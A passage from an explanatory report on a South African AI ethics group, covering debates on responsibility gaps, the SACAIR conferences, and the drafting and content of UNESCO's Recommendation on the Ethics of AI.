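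This is hard to reconcile with the progressive view. In 2022 Tollon exempted psychopaths from accountability because they cannot appreciate that they did wrong, but in the thesis that inability did not matter. He could reply that the later paper is about current machines and the earlier work about future ones. But the claim that machines care about nothing sounds like a claim about inner states, which he had said nobody could check. Judged by behaviour alone, the claim is also less secure now than in 2022, because today's language models can write a sensible account of how a refusal would affect the trader, though the lender's scoring model cannot.

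Another problem is that exempting the machine from blame does not make any person responsible. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, used it for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He would agree that the machine is not to blame. To show that AI leaves responsibility intact, Tollon also needs to identify a person who is to blame.

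In their joint paper, Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether such gaps exist. They trace the disagreement to an older one about whether *being* responsible or *holding* someone responsible comes first. On the first view, a person needs certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, before others may blame them. On the second, people's practices of blaming and excusing determine who is responsible, which seems to imply that toddlers would become responsible if enough people started blaming them. Defenders of the second view reply that blame must also be fitting.

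Most of the philosophers they discuss put capacities first but still disagree about responsibility gaps. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff think nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does if nobody could predict or control it. By the same reasoning, nobody would be to blame for the trader's refusal if neither the developers nor the lender could have foreseen it. Johannes Himmelreich replies that a commander who cannot control the weapon still controls the *risk* of harm. Likewise, the lender chose to use a model built for other borrowers. John Danaher points out that people may want to punish someone even when there is no suitable target, but Steven Kraaijeveld doubts that this urge is a good guide to who deserves blame.

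Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from people's practices instead. They could say the lender owes the trader an answer whether or not any employee deserves her anger.

Oimann and Tollon complain that this debate has dealt almost entirely with weapons and vehicles, and only in general terms. The details do matter. Himmelreich's reply works well for the loan because the lender could have tested the model on South African records before using it, but it would work less well for a harm that no reasonable test could have revealed.

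Mpho Tshivhase, a senior lecturer in the Pretoria philosophy department, would blame people from the start. The University of Pretoria (2021) published her response to a lecture by the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had proposed thinking of AI in terms of collaboration instead of domination. Tshivhase agrees that domination is the wrong idea, but she also rejects collaboration because it requires empathy, ethics and tacit knowledge. She argues that AI has only "mechanical autonomy". Its actions can have moral consequences, but it remains an amoral object, and treating it as an agent "indefensibly shifts moral responsibility from its creators". Nothing connects her with the ethics group, and her byline gives her post in the department and her presidency of the Philosophical Society of Southern Africa but does not mention CAIR.

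Her warning applies to the progressive view, because the lender has an obvious motive to say that the model made the decision. Tollon could reply that blaming the model need not excuse anyone else, just as two robbers can each be fully to blame for one robbery. But the progressive view matters most when an inquiry has failed to find a person at fault, and the prospect of blaming the model gives the lender a reason to hope that the inquiry fails.

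Tshivhase holds designers and developers mainly responsible. But if the developers had warned the lender not to use the model in South Africa, the lender should bear most of the blame. She could accept this, since she also calls for morally responsible deployment. Ruttkamp-Bloem demands that each AI actor answer for their own part, which would extend responsibility to the employee who passed on the score without looking at the application. The UNESCO Recommendation also opposes giving AI systems legal personality. These positions are of little help in deciding who should answer for the harm if everyone involved took reasonable care and the trader still lost her loan.

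Tollon's recent work seems to be about such cases. His CV lists a July 2026 talk on taking responsibility "in the absence of fault", a 2026 chapter with Shannon Vallor on "affirmative responsibility", and a forthcoming paper with Sasha Smit on epistemic injustice and "hermeneutic harm", the further harm victims suffer when they cannot make sense of what happened to them. The lorry driver example in Tollon's 2022 paper suggests one answer. Nobody blames the driver, but people still expect him to feel remorse, and he might apologise to the family and try to console them. Similarly, the lender could explain the refusal to the trader, apologise and reconsider her application before anyone has settled whose fault it was.

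## Conferences, teaching and work on international rules

The group presents its arguments to engineers mainly at the Southern African Conference for AI Research (SACAIR), which takes papers in philosophy and law as well as computer science. Governments encounter them mainly through Ruttkamp-Bloem's work on the UNESCO Recommendation and the several advisory posts she has held.

### SACAIR

CAIR held its first conference, the Forum for AI Research, in Cape Town in December 2019. The three Pretoria groups won the bid for the second conference, the first to use the name SACAIR. Its theme was "AI Transforming Humanity", and the University of Pretoria announced that the conference would also cover AI in the performing and visual arts. The organisers postponed it in the hope of meeting in person at a venue west of Johannesburg, but held it online from 22 to 26 February 2021, according to the University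 of Pretoria's *Upcoming Conferences* page.

Verbeek gave the opening keynote, *Artificial Intelligence and ethical disruption* (2021). Ruttkamp-Bloem draws on Verbeek's work in her papers. Verbeek also chaired COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, which Ruttkamp-Bloem had joined the year before.

Ethics was a small part of the programme. According to SACAIR, reviewers accepted 39 of the 53 papers they considered, including six of the nine submitted under the topic "AI for Ethics and Society". Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired that topic with Anne Gerdes of the University of Southern Denmark, and her own paper on actionable AI ethics was one of the six. The reviewers did not see authors' names, but some could probably guess them because the field has so few local specialists. The other accepted papers included one on moral relations between people and robots and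 one on how personalisation algorithms affect users' autonomy.

The ethics section has stayed small while the conference has grown. The main volume of proceedings had three ethics papers out of 19 in 2020. It had five out of 22 in 2023, going by the contents list in the USI Library catalogue, and three out of 36 in 2025, going by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The 2024 volume also had an ethics section, and reviewers chose the volume's 29 papers from 101 submissions, according to the bookseller Akademika.

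These volumes probably understate how many philosophers attend. Since at least 2024, according to EasyChair's copy of that year's call, only the ethics track has accepted extended abstracts, which authors can present but not publish in the proceedings. The published papers are still close to the group's interests. They include a 2023 criticism of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's case for giving unmanned weapons ethical autonomy, and an argument that AI literacy is a "primary good", John Rawls's term for something that people would want whatever else they wanted from life.

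Ruttkamp-Bloem now sits on SACAIR's six-member steering committee with Gerber and de Waal, who helped her run the 2020 conference. Gerber has since moved to Stellenbosch. The seventh SACAIR was due to take place in KwaZulu-Natal from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with the theme "Power, Justice, and the Governance of AI". In her *Call for Papers* (2026), Ruttkamp-Bloem asks for perspectives from the global South as "central rather than peripheral" and complains that a few companies and states have too much influence over AI. The ethics track covers data ethics, machine ethics, social robots, neuroethics, law and governance. The theme of the whole conference now falls within the ethics group's field, although papers on machine learning will no doubt still outnumber the rest.

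### Seminars and public education

The group also runs its own events, and the best documented is the CAIR AI 4 Society symposium. The group advertised one for January 2024 at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study, the day before the Philosophical Society of Southern Africa (PSSA) met there. The symposium had room for only 12 papers. According to PSSA's *CAIR AI 4 Society Symposium Series*, the organisers preferred the theme "AI and Agency" but would consider any philosophical paper on AI, and delegates paid R725 (about US$40). Philosophers already travelling to Stellenbosch could easily come a day early, so the symposium was likely to draw a different audience from SACAIR's.

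SACAIR includes a day of tutorials and a student-run "unconference" where students can meet possible employers. There is no public record of a course or summer school under the group's name. The group probably does most of its teaching through the philosophy department's ordinary degrees and thesis supervision. Ruttkamp-Bloem heads the department and coordinates the university's programme in philosophy, politics and economics.

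She has also argued for educating people who will never enrol at a university. In *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, she said that "we" were trying to introduce a public Digital Ambassador programme in South Africa, as Rwanda had done. She didn't say whether "we" meant the group, the university or the country, and it is unclear whether the programme ever started. She argued that awareness campaigns reach people in cities, and even there miss the poorest, so someone has to visit rural communities that may have no electricity and talk to people about what AI could do to their lives. She suggested starting with concrete cases, such as the surveillance cameras all over Johannesburg, and encouraging people to ask what happens to the footage.

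### How UNESCO's Recommendation came about

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In November 2019 its General Conference of member states asked for a global standard on the ethics of AI. The director-general, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts in March 2020 to draft it, and Ruttkamp-Bloem was elected their chair. In Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, she said no such standard existed yet partly because AI affects so many parts of society and countries differ so much in their readiness for it.

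The experts worked online because of the pandemic. They wrote a first version between late March and early May 2020, and UNESCO consulted on it over the summer. More than 800 people and organisations responded online and about 1,000 people took part in regional meetings and workshops, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Together they made more than 50,000 comments, or over 2,000 for each expert. The group had only until early September to revise the text, so UNESCO's staff must have done much of the sorting.

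Governments had more say after that. Kaushik (2021) explains in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* that member states sent written comments and that a committee of technical and legal experts they had chosen revised the draft. The committee approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November. Readers can compare the expert group's 2020 draft with the adopted text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to see what the group contributed.

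### What the Recommendation contains

The Recommendation has three layers. The values are ideals meant to motivate people, the principles make the values more specific, and the policy areas set out how governments should act on them.

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| 4 values | Human rights and dignity; flourishing of the environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
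| 10 principles | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight and determination; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; awareness and literacy; adaptive governance that involves many parties |
| 11 policy areas | Ethical impact assessment; ethical governance; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and social well-being |

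The rule against legal personality for AI illustrates how the layers connect. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and be sued, which includes companies as well as people. Under the principle of human oversight, states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to people or to "existing legal entities". Under the principle of responsibility, liability should fall on AI actors according to their role. In the policy area on governance, these principles become advice to legislators, who should clarify their liability laws where necessary and not give AI systems legal personality.

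This would mean that the trader whose loan application the lender's model had refused could sue the lender or the developers, and neither could tell her to sue the software instead, which has no money. Before she needed to sue, she would be helped by the principle on transparency, which is that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a staff member with the power to correct it.

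The rule is about law, so it doesn't settle whether a machine could be a *moral* agent. Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds, and a state could deny legal personality to a machine that had a mind.

The experts' 2020 draft contained this rule, and its wording survived the negotiations unchanged, but the text around it changed. Where the draft referred to the "behaviour" of AI systems and algorithms, the adopted text refers to their "functioning". The reason isn't recorded, but "functioning" suits a tool better than an agent. The negotiators also added that liability should correspond to each actor's role, which makes it harder to put all the blame on one party.

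### Values from outside the global North

In the Rathenau interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that the Recommendation stood out because it was based on values instead of legal norms. This, she said, allowed the experts to bring in ideas that a mainly European group would have missed. Earlier guidelines came from the global North and had at most one African contributor. She also raised practical grievances, describing West Africans who labelled traffic images for self-driving car companies in sweatshop-like conditions, for a technology they would never use.

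The interview quotes her as saying that the group had four experts "from each region in Africa", which would have filled most of its 24 seats. She probably meant four from each region of the world, including Africa.

Her main example was the fourth value, which the 2020 draft called "Living in harmony and peace". She said it combined ubuntu with Latin American and Asian ideas about living in harmony with nature. In her account of ubuntu, anyone who denies another person's dignity also denies their own.

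The draft comes close to this. It describes each person as part of something larger, "which is diminished when others are diminished in any way". In the adopted text, the whole instead "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". This is weaker, because the draft implies that a wrong to one person is a loss to everyone, including the person who did it, while the adopted wording could describe any team. The negotiators also removed "harmony" and "consensus" from the passage and added "just". They may have had a good reason to remove "harmony", since a government can use it as an excuse for silencing its critics.

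Some of the original survives, including an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", an unusual phrase for a document that diplomats negotiated. The preamble also still acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in debates on AI ethics. This is close to Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint about epistemic injustice, and the member states adopted it. So she is right that ideas from outside the global North got into the text, though less of them than her interview suggests. Unlike the environment, which is another of the four values, interconnectedness has no policy area of its own. This makes it easier for a government to endorse the idea without acting on it.

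The adopted text came closer to her view of trust. She objected that Europeans treated trustworthiness mostly as a technical matter of whether a system was robust, safe and accurate. She thinks it also involves respect for users, and that companies have to keep earning it. The text similarly treats trustworthiness as the result of applying all the principles together, including those on privacy and human oversight, so a perfectly accurate system could still be untrustworthy.

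### A text that binds nobody

The obvious criticism of the Recommendation is that states can ignore it. It says AI should not be used for social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct) or mass surveillance. But IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance, and that they can apply the text on a "voluntary" basis.

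The corresponding clause of the experts' draft recommended that states apply the draft's provisions, without the word "voluntary". Later negotiations added that word and removed a paragraph asking states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI. They also strengthened the text in places, adding a sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance to the principle on proportionality. The draft had asked states to hold AI actors to human rights law while respecting local customs and religious traditions, and the adopted text adds that human rights take precedence.

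Ruttkamp-Bloem replies that values are meant to guide lawmakers, and that ethics can move faster than international law. A binding treaty would also have taken longer and probably attracted fewer states. A government that spies on its whole population may well be breaking human rights treaties it has already joined, so another binding text might not have stopped it. Her reply is convincing for a country that wants rules and has none, but it offers little to people whose government knows the rule on surveillance and ignores it.

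For countries that do want rules, UNESCO promised two tools. One, the readiness assessment, helps a government work out how well prepared its country is to apply the Recommendation. It covers the country's laws, schools, infrastructure and economy as well as its technology. The text describes readiness as a "dynamic status", so a government would have to repeat the assessment as conditions changed.

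The ethical impact assessment is for a particular AI system. Assessors should look for effects on human rights, workers and the environment, involve the public, and let outsiders review the system. Developers should test a system that may threaten human rights before they release it, in real-world conditions if necessary. In her interview, Ruttkamp-Bloem described a digital doctor app that arrived in Tanzania with medical data entirely from the global North and took almost two years to become useful there. An assessor could have found the problem before patients did by asking where the data came from or trying the app in one Tanzanian clinic.

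Ruttkamp-Bloem also worked on this stage. The World Science Forum's 2022 biography, *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, lists her as a member of the expert group on implementing the Recommendation, and HCSS says she contributed to the tools.

### Her other posts

Ruttkamp-Bloem joined COMEST in 2020 for a four-year term, as the only South African among its 18 members. She was its rapporteur by 2022 and its chair by about the end of 2023. She still described herself as chair in July 2026, in the signature to her *2nd CFP Southern African Conference for AI Research SACAIR 2026*, so she must have stayed on beyond the first term. Her other main posts are as follows:

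| Post | On record by | In her July 2026 signature |
|---|---|---|
| African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies | 2020 | No |
| Ethics roundtable of the African Union's development agency | 2022 | No |
| African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, task team on AI and robotics | 2022 | No |
| UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body | 2023 | No |
| World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems | March 2026 | Yes |
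| UNESCO Research Chair in AI for Community Resilience | July 2026 | Yes |

Ruttkamp-Bloem may still hold posts that her signature omits. In July, for instance, she left out her journal editorship, which she had included in March. But the UN advisory body has finished its work, publishing its final report in September 2024. The UN has since set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which includes Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at Pretoria, according to iAfrica. Marivate directs the university's African Institute for Data Science and AI, where Ruttkamp-Bloem is a senior faculty fellow.

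The African Commission's task team was working on a study of what AI, robotics and other new technologies mean for human and peoples' rights. Of her posts, the one on this team most closely fits her published arguments about African ideas and human rights law. She also advises companies, and has sat on an advisory board of the German software firm SAP. That gives her a chance to influence how a large firm behaves, but it also means she advises the kind of business her rules are meant to restrain.

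She presumably served on the international commission behind *Responsible by Design*, a September 2025 guidance report on military AI, since HCSS displays her biography with the report. The Recommendation had already stated that "as a rule" AI systems should not make life-and-death decisions. Under that rule, a program could suggest a target and a person would make the decision. But the words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, and an army could claim that a missile defence system, which has seconds to react, is one.

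Nobody from the group has a documented role in South Africa's national AI policy. The government withdrew the policy in April 2026, and a new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.
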